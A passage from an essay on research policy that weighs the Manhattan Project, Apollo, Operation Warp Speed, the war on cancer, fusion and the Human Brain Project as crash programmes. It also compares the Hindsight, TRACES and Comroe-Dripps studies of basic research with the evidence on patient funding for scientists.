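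| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $350 million | 19% |

In hindsight, the army could have had a bomb in July 1945 from plutonium alone and saved the roughly $1 billion it spent on the three uranium plants. Or it could have relied on uranium alone, saved $390 million at Hanford, and had a bomb only a few weeks later. Having both materials therefore saved little time, but it protected the project when, in July 1944, either material might still have failed. The army also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite did not work well in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project never needed heavy water on a large scale.

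### How much time did it save?

Nobody can rerun the 1940s without the project, so any estimate depends on imperfect comparisons.

One comparison is with forecasts from the time. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. The Americans took four years. But MAUD had chosen gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium and the electromagnetic method, and the American gaseous diffusion plant did not start production until 1945. MAUD's forecast was therefore too optimistic, and the gap is not evidence that the Manhattan Project was slow.

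American forecasts became more accurate as the work became more concrete. In March 1942 Bush thought a bomb was possible in 1944. That December, after engineers had reviewed the processes, he told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and it was ready almost exactly on that date.

Germany had a head start, since Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, but its scientists were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Wellerstein thinks the main reason is that Germany never turned its research into an industrial programme. Knowing about fission was not enough to produce a bomb within six years. But Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists and was losing a war, so its failure does not show how long an unhurried American effort would have taken.

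The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. It had important help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and had been passing it information since 1942, and from the knowledge, after Hiroshima, that a bomb was possible. But it was also recovering from a devastating invasion. The Soviet programme was a crash programme too, so the four-year gap does not show how much longer ordinary research would have taken. Britain, where the MAUD committee had done its work, did not test a bomb until 1952.

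Lenfle thinks that without the pressure of war the managers would probably have done more basic research before building anything, and that the bomb would have arrived years later. That seems right, because it would have been hard in peacetime to justify several enormous factories for processes that might not work. The project probably brought the bomb forward by at least several years, but the evidence does not allow a more exact figure. The project could not have sped up the discovery of fission, the breakthrough that made the bomb possible, because that happened before the project began.

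### How much of it was new science?

The spending suggests that the project was mostly industrial. About 80% of the money went on plants to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, while Los Alamos and other research together received about 8%. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that scientists had been needed for the bomb but could not have built it without industry. Wellerstein quotes this testimony to argue that the project was more a feat of production than of research.

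Still, 8% of the budget was about $144 million, nearly half of what American industry and government together had spent on research in 1940. It paid for a good deal of new science. Fermi's group produced the first chain reaction. Chemists learned how to extract plutonium, an element unknown three years earlier, and then scaled up the process about a billion times. Physicists working on implosion studied how solids behave under enormous pressure.

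The project also led to unplanned discoveries. In September 1944 the first Hanford reactor ran well for a few hours, then lost power and shut down. The next day it started again by itself. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbed neutrons until it decayed. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont had given the reactor many extra fuel tubes, although some scientists had thought this too cautious. The operators could therefore load more uranium and overcome the effect.

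People could describe most of the missing pieces in advance, such as a barrier with certain properties or a more accurate measurement, so the project could hire teams to look for them. The surprises, such as xenon, obstructed particular designs, and engineers could work around them without a new physical principle.

### One wartime programme among many

The bomb began as one of many projects at Bush's agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The government created its forerunner in June 1940 and expanded it into the OSRD a year later. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) count more than 2,200 OSRD contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

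The OSRD chose projects mainly because they could help win the current war, so it favoured the bomb over advanced rockets, which seemed more likely to matter in a later war. It also helped to develop radar, sonar, malaria drugs and penicillin. Some of its projects failed, and anyone who judges wartime research by the bomb alone will miss those failures. For example, despite early enthusiasm, chemists could not find a practical way to synthesise penicillin, and manufacturers grew it from mould instead.

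Radar may be an equally good example of acceleration. In 1946 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose laboratory led the work, said that five years of wartime effort had advanced the field by 25 years. MIT was judging its own project, so its estimate is weak evidence for the exact number. But radar had many peacetime uses, and wartime research had unusually lasting effects in its field.

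### Lasting effects on invention

Gross and Sampat tested whether the OSRD's spending changed where Americans invented things after the war. They divided patents into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that the OSRD had funded. Then they compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with larger and smaller shares. In simplified form, their equation is:

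ln(patents in year t) = β<sub>t</sub> × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect accounts for lasting differences between clusters, and the year effect accounts for national changes. The coefficient β<sub>t</sub> therefore measures whether clusters with a larger OSRD share had pulled ahead by year t.

The two kinds of cluster followed similar paths before the war and diverged afterwards. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20% more patents by 1960, relative to pre-war levels, and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, home of MIT and Harvard, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back almost to their pre-war level, and were more than ten times that level by 1965.

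Surprisingly, the effects of this five-year programme were still growing 25 years later. The most likely explanation is that the wartime work attracted skilled people and companies, which then attracted others. New companies entered these clusters, existing ones moved research there, and a few large companies dominated them less. Gross and Sampat also checked simpler explanations, but most of the growth did not come from patents that cited OSRD inventions or from companies that had worked for the OSRD. The effect was also similar whether or not the government paid for much research in the same cluster after the war.

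The study has some limits:

- The OSRD did not choose places at random. It went to whoever could do the work fastest, and nearly half its money went to MIT, Harvard and the California Institute of Technology. The similar pre-war trends make it less likely that the favoured clusters would have pulled ahead anyway, but they cannot rule it out.
- The effect came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s, and mostly from electrical and electronic technology. This is poor evidence that a large programme can create a centre of invention where there was none.
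- The method measures the gap between clusters. Patenting fell in clusters with little OSRD research, so some invention may only have moved from one place to another.

By 1970, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting in the fields where the OSRD had been most active, compared with fields where it had been less active. This suggests that wartime research changed what Americans invented, not only where they invented it. But the comparison does not show how much total invention increased, and most patents are not breakthroughs.

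### What secrecy cost

Secrecy made it easier to run the Manhattan Project quickly. Gosling argues that Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to what was in effect unlimited funding, while knowing almost nothing about the work. Secrecy also meant that few outsiders could question the project's rising cost or its change of purpose. It had begun out of fear of a German bomb, but by August 1944 its leaders thought Japan would probably be the target.

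It could also keep useful information from the project itself. Roosevelt had excluded the navy from the bomb programme, and Groves was not up to date on Abelson's thermal diffusion work when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it. If he had been, the thermal diffusion plant might have started earlier.

Secrecy also affected inventors outside the project. In 1940 Congress allowed the patent office to order applicants to keep an invention secret. The office could then withhold the patent until it lifted the order. A study by Gross, summarised by Gross and Sampat, found that at the height of the war these orders covered more than half of patents in fields such as radar, atomic energy, cryptography and synthetic materials, and 90% in some fields. It also found that companies that were not government suppliers moved away from patenting in the affected subjects, and that the orders kept some inventions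 off the market and made it harder for other people to build on them.

Gross also found evidence that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. But they could not prevent a leak from inside the programme, and Fuchs went on passing nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union until 1949.

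## Why did some later crash programmes succeed and others fall short?

Politicians have often called for a new Manhattan Project or a new Apollo. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) gives an early example. In January 1971, eighteen months after Apollo met its deadline, President Nixon asked for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" to conquer cancer. More than fifty years later, cancer still kills over 600,000 Americans a year.

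The table compares Apollo and the war on cancer with four other programmes.

| Programme | Goal | What people already knew | Money and years | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion | Electricity from joining light atomic nuclei | The reaction, but not how to contain the hot fuel | Tens of billions of dollars worldwide since 1951 | More electricity out than in | Not achieved by 2026 |
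| Apollo | A man on the Moon and safely back by the end of 1969 | How to build large rockets and send people into space | About $28 billion, including preparatory flights, 1960–73 | The crew lands and returns | Success in July 1969 |
| War on cancer | To "conquer" cancer | How to cure a few cancers, but not what drives most of them | $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years; began in 1971 and continues | None agreed | US death rate down by about a third since 1991, no general cure |
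| Human Genome Project | The sequence of human DNA by 2005 | A method that worked but was slow and expensive | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, 1990–2003 | Completeness and error rate | Success two years early |
| Human Brain Project | A computer simulation of the human brain | How single nerve cells fire, but little of the brain's wiring | About €600 million, 2013–23 | None agreed | Brain atlases and computing tools, no simulated brain |
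| Operation Warp Speed | Hundreds of millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2020 | A vaccine design that was ready for testing | About $20 billion on vaccines by April 2021 | Trial results and doses delivered | Two vaccines authorised in December 2020, most doses months late |

### The Moon and the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could send people to the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. NASA's head, Paine, had already called the comparison a "non sequitur" in *Space-Age Management and City Administration* (1969), because organising technology for a space flight is far simpler than organising the people of a city.

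Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, argues that practical knowledge advances fastest where people can run a well-defined experiment, get a clear result and repeat it somewhere else. Sailors learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, because "drink lime juice" is an instruction anyone can follow and the result is easy to see. But a teaching method that works in one school often fails in another. Nobody can describe exactly what the first teacher did, and the lasting effects may take years to appear. Nelson concludes that heavy spending is unlikely to improve practice where understanding is weak.

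He and the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz later proposed three rules for when research is likely to solve a social problem, which Hill, in *three rules for technological fixes*, lists. In plainer words, they are:

- The technology itself must do most of the work of turning the cause into the desired effect. Vaccines do this reliably because they deal with almost all the variables that matter, according to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.
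- People must be able to judge the effects without much argument.
- The research must improve a standard technology that already exists.

Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, apply similar reasoning to proposals for an Apollo programme on climate change. In both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, they argue, the government wanted one specific solution and was effectively its only customer. Clean energy has to persuade millions of buyers around the world who already own equipment that works. Early versions of clean energy technologies tend to be expensive and unreliable, and they improve through decades of use. Mowery and his co-authors therefore favour a price on carbon and long-term support for many technologies.

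Taken together, these arguments suggest that a crash programme suits a problem with a known principle, one customer and a clear end point.

### Apollo built on existing rockets

Apollo meets all three conditions. President Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, twenty days after Alan Shepard became the first American in space. NASA could not yet reach the Moon, but Wernher von Braun's engineers were already working on the Saturn rockets when NASA took over their group in 1960, according to American Spacecraft's *Building Saturn*. Work on the Moon rocket's large F-1 engine also began before Apollo, with a study for the Air Force, as American Spacecraft's *Aerospace Alphabet* describes.

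Apollo's engineers could list most of the remaining problems and work on them separately. For example, nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit, so astronauts practised it near Earth in 1966, before anyone had to do it near the Moon. Some problems still took NASA by surprise. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968.

Apollo's money went mainly on engineering. Kantor and Whalley report that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it took 4.4% of federal spending. In 1965 about 411,000 people worked for NASA or its contractors, and universities employed only 1.7% of them. The whole lunar effort cost $28 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*.

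Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, gives a rough idea of how much money mattered. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projects about $105 billion for Artemis. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to the landing. Artemis began in 2017 and had not landed anyone by March 2026, although its engineers know far more than Apollo's did. Lower spending is probably one reason Artemis has taken longer, but it is also more ambitious, with longer stays on the Moon among its aims.

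### A genome with thousands of users

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA within fifteen years. Frederick Sanger had published a practical way of reading DNA in 1977, and by 1986 a machine could do part of the work. The principle was known, but applying it to a whole human genome was still too expensive.

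The leaders of the Human Genome Project could measure their progress in letters of DNA read per year, cost per letter and errors per letter. In 1998 they set a target of 500 million letters a year at no more than 25 cents each. By November 2002 the laboratories were reading 1.4 billion a year at under 9 cents each. Competition may have helped too. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome by 2001, and the public project then brought forward its date for a first draft.

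Celera's plan also suggests that somebody would have sequenced the genome without a public programme, perhaps at about the same time. The comparison is imperfect because Celera used the public project's data. Without the public programme, the main difference might have been who could use the sequence. Mowery and colleagues note that public and charitable funding helped to keep it open to many firms.

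The Human Genome Project succeeded even though its sequence had thousands of users and no single customer. Researchers could download the data without replacing any equipment or asking anyone's permission. But the 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, and another group completed it in 2022. Medical benefits also came more slowly than many people had hoped when politicians celebrated the first draft in 2000. The sequence did not show what most genes did in disease.

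### What Warp Speed shortened

Operation Warp Speed can seem to have produced a breakthrough on demand. In April 2020 a New York Times editorial warned that a covid-19 vaccine would probably not come soon, because the fastest vaccine until then had taken four years to develop. American regulators authorised two that December. Both used messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of a cell that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives the body instructions for making one of a virus's proteins, so that the immune system can learn to recognise it.

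Researchers had spent thirty years removing the obstacles to this idea:

- In 1990 a team injected mRNA into mice and showed that their muscles made the protein it described.
- Injected mRNA could cause severe inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of its building blocks largely prevented this. They won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2023.
- mRNA breaks down quickly and does not easily enter cells. Chemists learned to wrap RNA in tiny droplets of fat, and American regulators approved the first drug that used them in 2018.

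A separate line of research dealt with the spike, the protein that a coronavirus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and antibodies that recognise only the later shape may not stop the virus. In 2013 scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) solved a similar problem in another respiratory virus by locking the equivalent protein in its earlier shape. By 2017 they and their colleagues had done the same for the spike of the MERS coronavirus by changing two of its amino acids.

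Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Within days, the NIH and the company Moderna had designed a vaccine with the same two changes. They gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March, before Warp Speed existed, so the programme cannot have sped up the design. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, also judge that earlier investment in such technologies seems to have been crucial.

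Warp Speed shortened the later stages. It began after an adviser to President Trump called for a "Manhattan Project" with "multiple shots on goal". Its managers supported eight vaccines of four types, paid for large trials, and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. They also paid companies to expand their factories and start production during the trials. Companies normally wait for the results, because most experimental vaccines fail and a factory for a failed vaccine may be worth little.

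Building early made sense because each day of the pandemic was so expensive. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion by the end of 2021, or about $22 billion a day over two years. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion, its vaccine has a 20% chance of working, and building early would save 180 days if it does. On average, building early would waste $800 million and save 36 days. Even if each of those days prevented only 1% of the daily loss, the expected benefit would be about $8 billion.

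Backing several vaccine candidates was useful because not all of them did well. Of the six that the government named publicly, regulators authorised two in 2020 and a third in February 2021. Sanofi and GSK had to change their vaccine after it produced a weak immune response in older people.

It is hard to say how many months the programme saved. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took no American development money, although the US government agreed in July 2020 to pay $1.95 billion for their first 100 million doses if the vaccine worked. They won authorisation a week before Moderna. This suggests that a good vaccine might have appeared in 2020 without Warp Speed's research funding, but Pfizer was an unusually large company and had a guaranteed buyer. The programme probably affected the number of doses available in early 2021 more than the date of the first one.

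Even so, it fell far short of its delivery target. Only about three million Americans had received a first dose by the end of 2020. Gross and Sampat contrast this with wartime research, whose main user, the military, could send new equipment wherever it wanted. The government bought the COVID-19 vaccines, but states, hospitals and pharmacies had to distribute them, and each person had to decide whether to accept one. By late April 2021, however, Americans had received more than 200 million doses.

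### Cancer in 1971

When the war on cancer began, doctors could already cure some patients with Hodgkin's lymphoma and childhood leukaemia, and supporters of the law that launched it hoped for a general cure within a few years. But nobody knew what made most cancers grow. Many researchers suspected viruses, and the National Cancer Institute spent heavily on looking for them. In 1976 a group in San Francisco showed that a gene that caused cancer in chickens had come from a normal gene in the chickens' own cells. Researchers learned only later that damage to a person's ordinary genes drives most cancers, and that different cancers involve different damage.

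Congress also wanted quick applications. Mowery and colleagues note that it pressed the NIH to use contracts more than ordinary research grants. Contracts specify what researchers must deliver and when, so they work well when both sides can describe the product in advance. In 1971, no one could have described a drug that acted on a gene that had not yet been discovered.

The campaign had no clear end point either, since cancer is more than a hundred diseases. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for an ageing population, kept rising until 1991. By 2023 it had fallen by about a third because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. About 70% of patients now survive for at least five years, compared with about half in the mid-1970s, though some of that increase arises because survival is measured from diagnosis, which now happens earlier.

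Progress against cancer has been very uneven. In 2002 Nelson contrasted testicular cancer, which doctors could usually cure, with breast cancer, where they still disagreed about which treatments worked. His view of breast cancer now looks too gloomy, because the American death rate from it has fallen by more than 40% since 1989. Nixon's programme had an unrealistic deadline and failed as a crash programme, but it paid for much of the research behind these gains.

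### Why fusion fits badly

Fusion is a difficult case for the theory, because its principle seems to have been known. Physicists produced fusion reactions in the 1930s, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. The goal, a power station that produces more electricity than it uses, is also clear.

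Physicists lacked a way to contain fusion fuel, which usually has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and magnetic fields can hold it away from the walls. But plasmas turned out to be unstable and to lose heat much faster than early researchers had expected. So although physicists knew that fusion releases energy, they did not know how to build a reactor.

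Fusion experiments were also slow, because a larger machine can take decades to build, whereas a laboratory can try a new way of reading DNA in days. The partners in ITER, an international reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start it about ten years later. Under the schedule they announced in 2024, it will not run on its full fuel mixture until 2039.

Fusion has arguably never had a crash programme. In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration plant by about 2000, but never provided the money, and American spending on magnetic fusion fell over the following decade. The missed date is therefore weak evidence that money could not have helped. A fully funded programme might still have built several expensive reactors of the wrong kind.

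The best-known recent success in fusion came from the National Ignition Facility in California, which was built mainly for nuclear weapons research. In December 2022 it fired lasers at a pellet of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. By 2025 it had raised the output to 8.6 megajoules. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. A power station that turned 40% of the 8.6 megajoules into electricity would recover about 3.4 megajoules, or roughly 1% of what the lasers had used. More efficient lasers would narrow the gap, and several private companies are building other kinds of fusion machine. No fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid in 2026.

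### A brain without a test

The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that researchers could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made his Human Brain Project one of its two largest research programmes and planned to spend about €1 billion on it over a decade.

Scientists had understood how a single nerve cell fires since the 1950s. But the human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and nobody had mapped how they connect. When planning began, the only animal with a complete wiring diagram was a worm with 302 nerve cells, and nobody could yet reproduce all of its behaviour in a computer. It was also unclear how much detail a simulation would need. A model could have run on a supercomputer without anyone being able to tell whether it worked like a brain.

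In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the aims and management of the Human Brain Project. A review agreed with many of their complaints, and the project replaced its leadership and shifted its focus mainly to building shared tools. By its end in 2023 it had produced detailed brain atlases, a data service and new kinds of computer hardware. Many scientists use these tools, but a funder could have commissioned them in 2013 without promising a simulated brain.

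### How well do the conditions hold up?

Only Apollo meets all three conditions, yet the genome project also succeeded, and Warp Speed largely did. The condition about customers seems to matter more for getting something into wide use than for getting it to work, so it affects the third of the three dates between discovery and use more than the second. This supports Mowery and his co-authors' point that clean energy can do little for the climate until people around the world adopt it.

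A clear end point does not guarantee success either, as fusion shows. The best single guide in these cases is whether somebody had already made a small or partial version work. Rockets had put people into space before Kennedy called for a Moon landing, biologists had sequenced short pieces of DNA before the Human Genome Project, and a similar coronavirus vaccine had protected mice before Covid-19. Nobody had built a small fusion reactor that produced net energy or convincingly simulated a whole brain. Even the Manhattan Project roughly fits this pattern, because Roosevelt approved full-scale construction a few weeks after Fermi's first chain reaction.

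This pattern is tentative, because a rule that fits six cases is easy to find after the fact. Nelson and his colleagues also had Apollo and the Manhattan Project in mind when they proposed their conditions, so those two successes cannot be used to test the conditions. The Human Brain Project and Warp Speed are better tests because they came later. The Human Brain Project lacked all three conditions and fell short, while Warp Speed had a clear goal and a promising design, and mostly succeeded.

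Judging crash programmes by well-known cases is also misleading, as it was with failed forecasts. Suppose governments run 20 crash programmes and 5 succeed. If people remember 4 of the successes but only 3 of the 15 failures, they will think more than half of such programmes work, when the true rate is 25%.

Some programmes also fail at first and prove useful later. Gross and Sampat describe an American wartime project that tested thousands of possible malaria drugs. Its main success, chloroquine, came too late for the war, but doctors relied on it for decades afterwards. Some historians think that the failed wartime work on synthetic penicillin helped chemists make the versions sold in the 1950s. People counting successes can easily forget programmes like these, which are also hard to classify as successes or failures.

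### Did Apollo make the economy grow?

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, tested whether the new technology from a moonshot pays for the programme even if the goal itself has little economic value, as supporters often argue. They looked at American manufacturing and found "only modest" economic effects.

NASA chose capable contractors, which might have grown anyway, so Kantor and Whalley identified which industries in which counties already had skills suited to space work before the space race began. They used declassified CIA reports to list the technologies in the Soviet space programme, then searched American patents from before 1958 for similar ones. They compared the growth of the industries with these skills to that of others from 1947 to 1992. The two groups had followed similar trends before the space race.

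*Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) found that the favoured industries grew about 35% to 50% more than others in measures such as employment and output. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The space firms became larger without becoming much more productive, and the effects were no greater by the early 1990s.

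Kantor and Whalley also estimated that each dollar of space spending added about 30 cents to local output, a multiplier of about 0.3. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The estimate is not very reliable, because the study's 2023 draft put it at 1.6, close to estimates for other spending at the time. More importantly, neither version found any sign that new technology had made neighbouring firms more productive.

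The study could still have missed some benefits. It covers manufacturing in large urban counties, and leaves out NASA's spending at universities and at its own research centres. Comparing counties is also a poor way to detect gains that reach the whole country at once. For example, Apollo's guidance computer used integrated circuits when few other customers wanted them. If NASA's orders helped make chips cheaper for everyone, counties without space firms would have gained as well.

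Wartime research had longer-lasting effects, at least on patents, which kept rising for decades in the places that had done most of the research. Patents and productivity are different measures, so the results do not conflict. Kantor suggests that Apollo's effects may have been weaker because its engineers mostly sped up and combined existing ideas.

### Mazzucato's case for missions

In *Mission Economy* (2021), the economist Mariana Mazzucato draws a more hopeful lesson from Apollo. She argues that governments should go beyond correcting market failures by choosing ambitious public goals, setting measurable targets with deadlines, and using grants, loans and purchases to get many industries working on them. She also argues that governments should allow several competing solutions and that the public should share in the profits as well as the risks. She credits Apollo with advances in computing,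 materials and software that nobody could have planned in detail.

Mazzucato accepts that social problems are harder than a Moon landing, because they also involve politics, regulation and people's behaviour. She thinks they need broader missions in which citizens help to set the goals. Her ideas influenced the European Union, which in 2021 adopted missions on cancer, oceans, soil, adapting to climate change, and making 100 cities climate-neutral by 2030.

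Mazzucato's critics doubt that Apollo supports a programme as broad as hers. According to Kantor and Whalley, she argues that NASA's good coordination and its scientists' sense of purpose brought unusually high returns. They reply that the economic effects were ordinary, and cite surveys from the early 1970s in which space scientists described NASA's contribution to most technologies as incremental. Setting a target and a deadline also does not supply a scientific principle that is still undiscovered, as the cancer programme showed, or persuade millions of households to replace their heating.

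Mazzucato's argument is stronger as advice on how to run a programme than as a prediction about growth. Warp Speed did several things she recommends, including supporting competing solutions and promising to buy the results. Whalley suggests judging a mission by the value of completing it, without assuming other benefits will follow. By that standard, Warp Speed was an excellent investment, while Apollo's value depends on how much people cared about reaching the Moon first. Kantor thinks wider economic benefits are more likely when public money pays for fundamental science.

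## Does patient basic research yield more breakthroughs than targeted research?

In the 1960s and 1970s, three teams traced important inventions back to the work behind them to find out how much new technology depends on basic research. They reached very different answers, mainly because they looked back over different periods and defined basic research differently. Economists have since compared scientists and grants directly. Their results support patient funding, but no study has shown that basic research in general produces more breakthroughs than targeted research for the same money.

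### Tracing inventions to their origins

By the mid-1960s the Pentagon had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the Second World War and wanted to know what it had gained. In Project Hindsight, teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft. They looked for advances that earlier equipment for the same job had not used, then found out who had made each advance, when and why. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 of these advances, or "events".

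Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Nearly all the science had also served a practical need. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected research, which was not aimed at a particular problem.

The results, which the Pentagon first released in 1966, alarmed supporters of basic research. That year, President Johnson said a great deal of basic research had been done, but "the time has come to zero in on the targets".

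The National Science Foundation responded by funding its own study, the IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It traced five inventions back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ceramics used in computer memory, and a technique for trapping molecules in frozen gas. About 70% of the key events were "non-mission" research, done to understand something without special regard for its use. Another 20% were research for a particular application, and 10% were development.

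Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, worried that the government would apply lessons from weapons development to medicine. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine of the previous 30 years, such as open-heart surgery. With more than 140 advisers, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had needed and picked out 529 key articles. In 1976 they reported that 62% of the articles described basic research.

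| Study | What the researchers traced | How far back they looked | Share they credited to basic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight, 1966 | 710 advances behind 20 weapon systems | To 1945, about 20 years | 0.3% |
| TRACES, 1968 | Key events behind five civilian inventions | As far as the 1850s | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps, 1976 | 529 key articles behind ten medical advances | No fixed limit | 62% |

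### How much did the time window matter?

Critics of Hindsight said that it didn't look back far enough by covering only the 20 years since 1945, and its own data support them. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so the study was bound to miss much of the undirected research.

The dates in TRACES allow an estimate of the window's effect. About 70% of the non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the invention, compared with only 38% of the events aimed at an application. Suppose that, of 100 events, 70 were non-mission research, 20 were research for an application and 10 were development. Somebody who looked back only 20 years would find 21 of the non-mission events, about 12 of the events aimed at an application and, if all the development was recent, all 10 development events.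 The non-mission share would fall from 70% to just under half.

Even after that large drop, basic research accounts for far more than 0.3%. The studies also differed in what they counted. Hindsight compared each weapon with its predecessor, so it left out anything that both had used. Engineers relied on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations in every missile, but neither would appear as an event. Making a new material with no application in mind could count as non-mission research in TRACES but as technology in Hindsight. TRACES also covered new kinds of product, which probably owed more to recent discoveries than an improved torpedo did.

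Both studies counted events without weighting them by importance. The transistor changed almost every weapon that used electronics, but it could get no more weight than a slightly better component. Isenson himself wrote that people who did not know wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor, however much they wanted a smaller amplifier. The Pentagon's preface to his report conceded that the project had not examined the role of basic science.

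Project Hindsight provides more convincing evidence that targeted research can supply missing knowledge. Officials began developing the Lance missile after being wrongly assured that they already had the science and technology it needed. About 41% of the advances the team identified for Lance came after development had started. Across all 20 systems, 61% of advances came from work aimed at a specific military system.

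The project also found that the science used in the most weapons came from research that was not tied to any one weapon. This science included information theory, transistors, rocket propellants and the guidance instruments that let a missile track its own position. The people who directed the research knew engineers' problems in detail, which puts much of it in Pasteur's Quadrant. In several cases the successful researcher had disagreed with other experts about which approach would work, left the group and found money elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding.

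### What counted as basic in medicine?

Comroe and Dripps defined basic research broadly, to include any study whose author tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the author was trying to cure a disease. By this definition, 62% of their key articles were basic, but only 41% had no stated clinical interest, so at least 21% were both basic and clinically oriented. A funder could have paid for those studies as part of a programme against heart disease.

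In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies but could not. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their advisers or settled disagreements, and there was no clear rule for what made a body of knowledge essential. For example, doctors already knew that giving steroids to women in premature labour could help their babies' lungs, but the treatment became standard only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential too, and a historian could add such items almost indefinitely.

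Grant and colleagues then tried a repeatable method. For five advances, including steroids and mechanical ventilation, they collected papers from 1995 to 1999 and listed everything those papers cited. They kept the most-cited 5%, listed what those had cited, and continued until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

They warned readers not to make too much of these figures, with good reason. Their four generations reached back only about 17 years, even less than Hindsight did. Scientists also stop citing a discovery once everybody knows it, so the method tends to miss the oldest and most widely used ideas.

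None of these studies can show how a government should divide its budget, because they all started with successes and left out the research that led nowhere. Suppose 60% of the key papers behind a set of inventions were basic, but basic research had received 80% of the money. Targeted research would have produced 40% of the key papers with 20% of the money, making it more than twice as productive per dollar. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to start with the funding and track what it produces.

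### Patient funding for excellent biologists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared two groups of American biologists in *Incentives and Creativity*. One group had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity that funds people rather than projects. It appoints them for at least five years, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. The other group relied on NIH grants, which usually lasted three to five years, required a detailed project description, and were unlikely to be renewed if the project failed.

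The charity chooses outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison with other scientists would have been unfair. The economists compared 73 people it appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records most resembled the appointees', then compared how much each group's record changed. For example, if the appointees went from two highly cited papers to five, and similar prizewinners went from two to three and a half, the estimated effect would be one and a half papers.

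The appointees published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment. New keywords appeared in their papers more often, which suggests that they were trying new subjects. The increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Azoulay told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

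This study is some of the best evidence for patience, but it can't completely isolate the effect of patience. The charity also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and its selectors may have seen promise that publication records did not show. The scientists in both groups were also among the best in their fields, so the same terms might do less for an average laboratory.

More importantly, most of the scientists in both groups were doing basic research. The comparison is between patient and impatient funding, and a targeted programme can be patient too. A funder trying to cure malaria could give good scientists ten years and let them change their approach.

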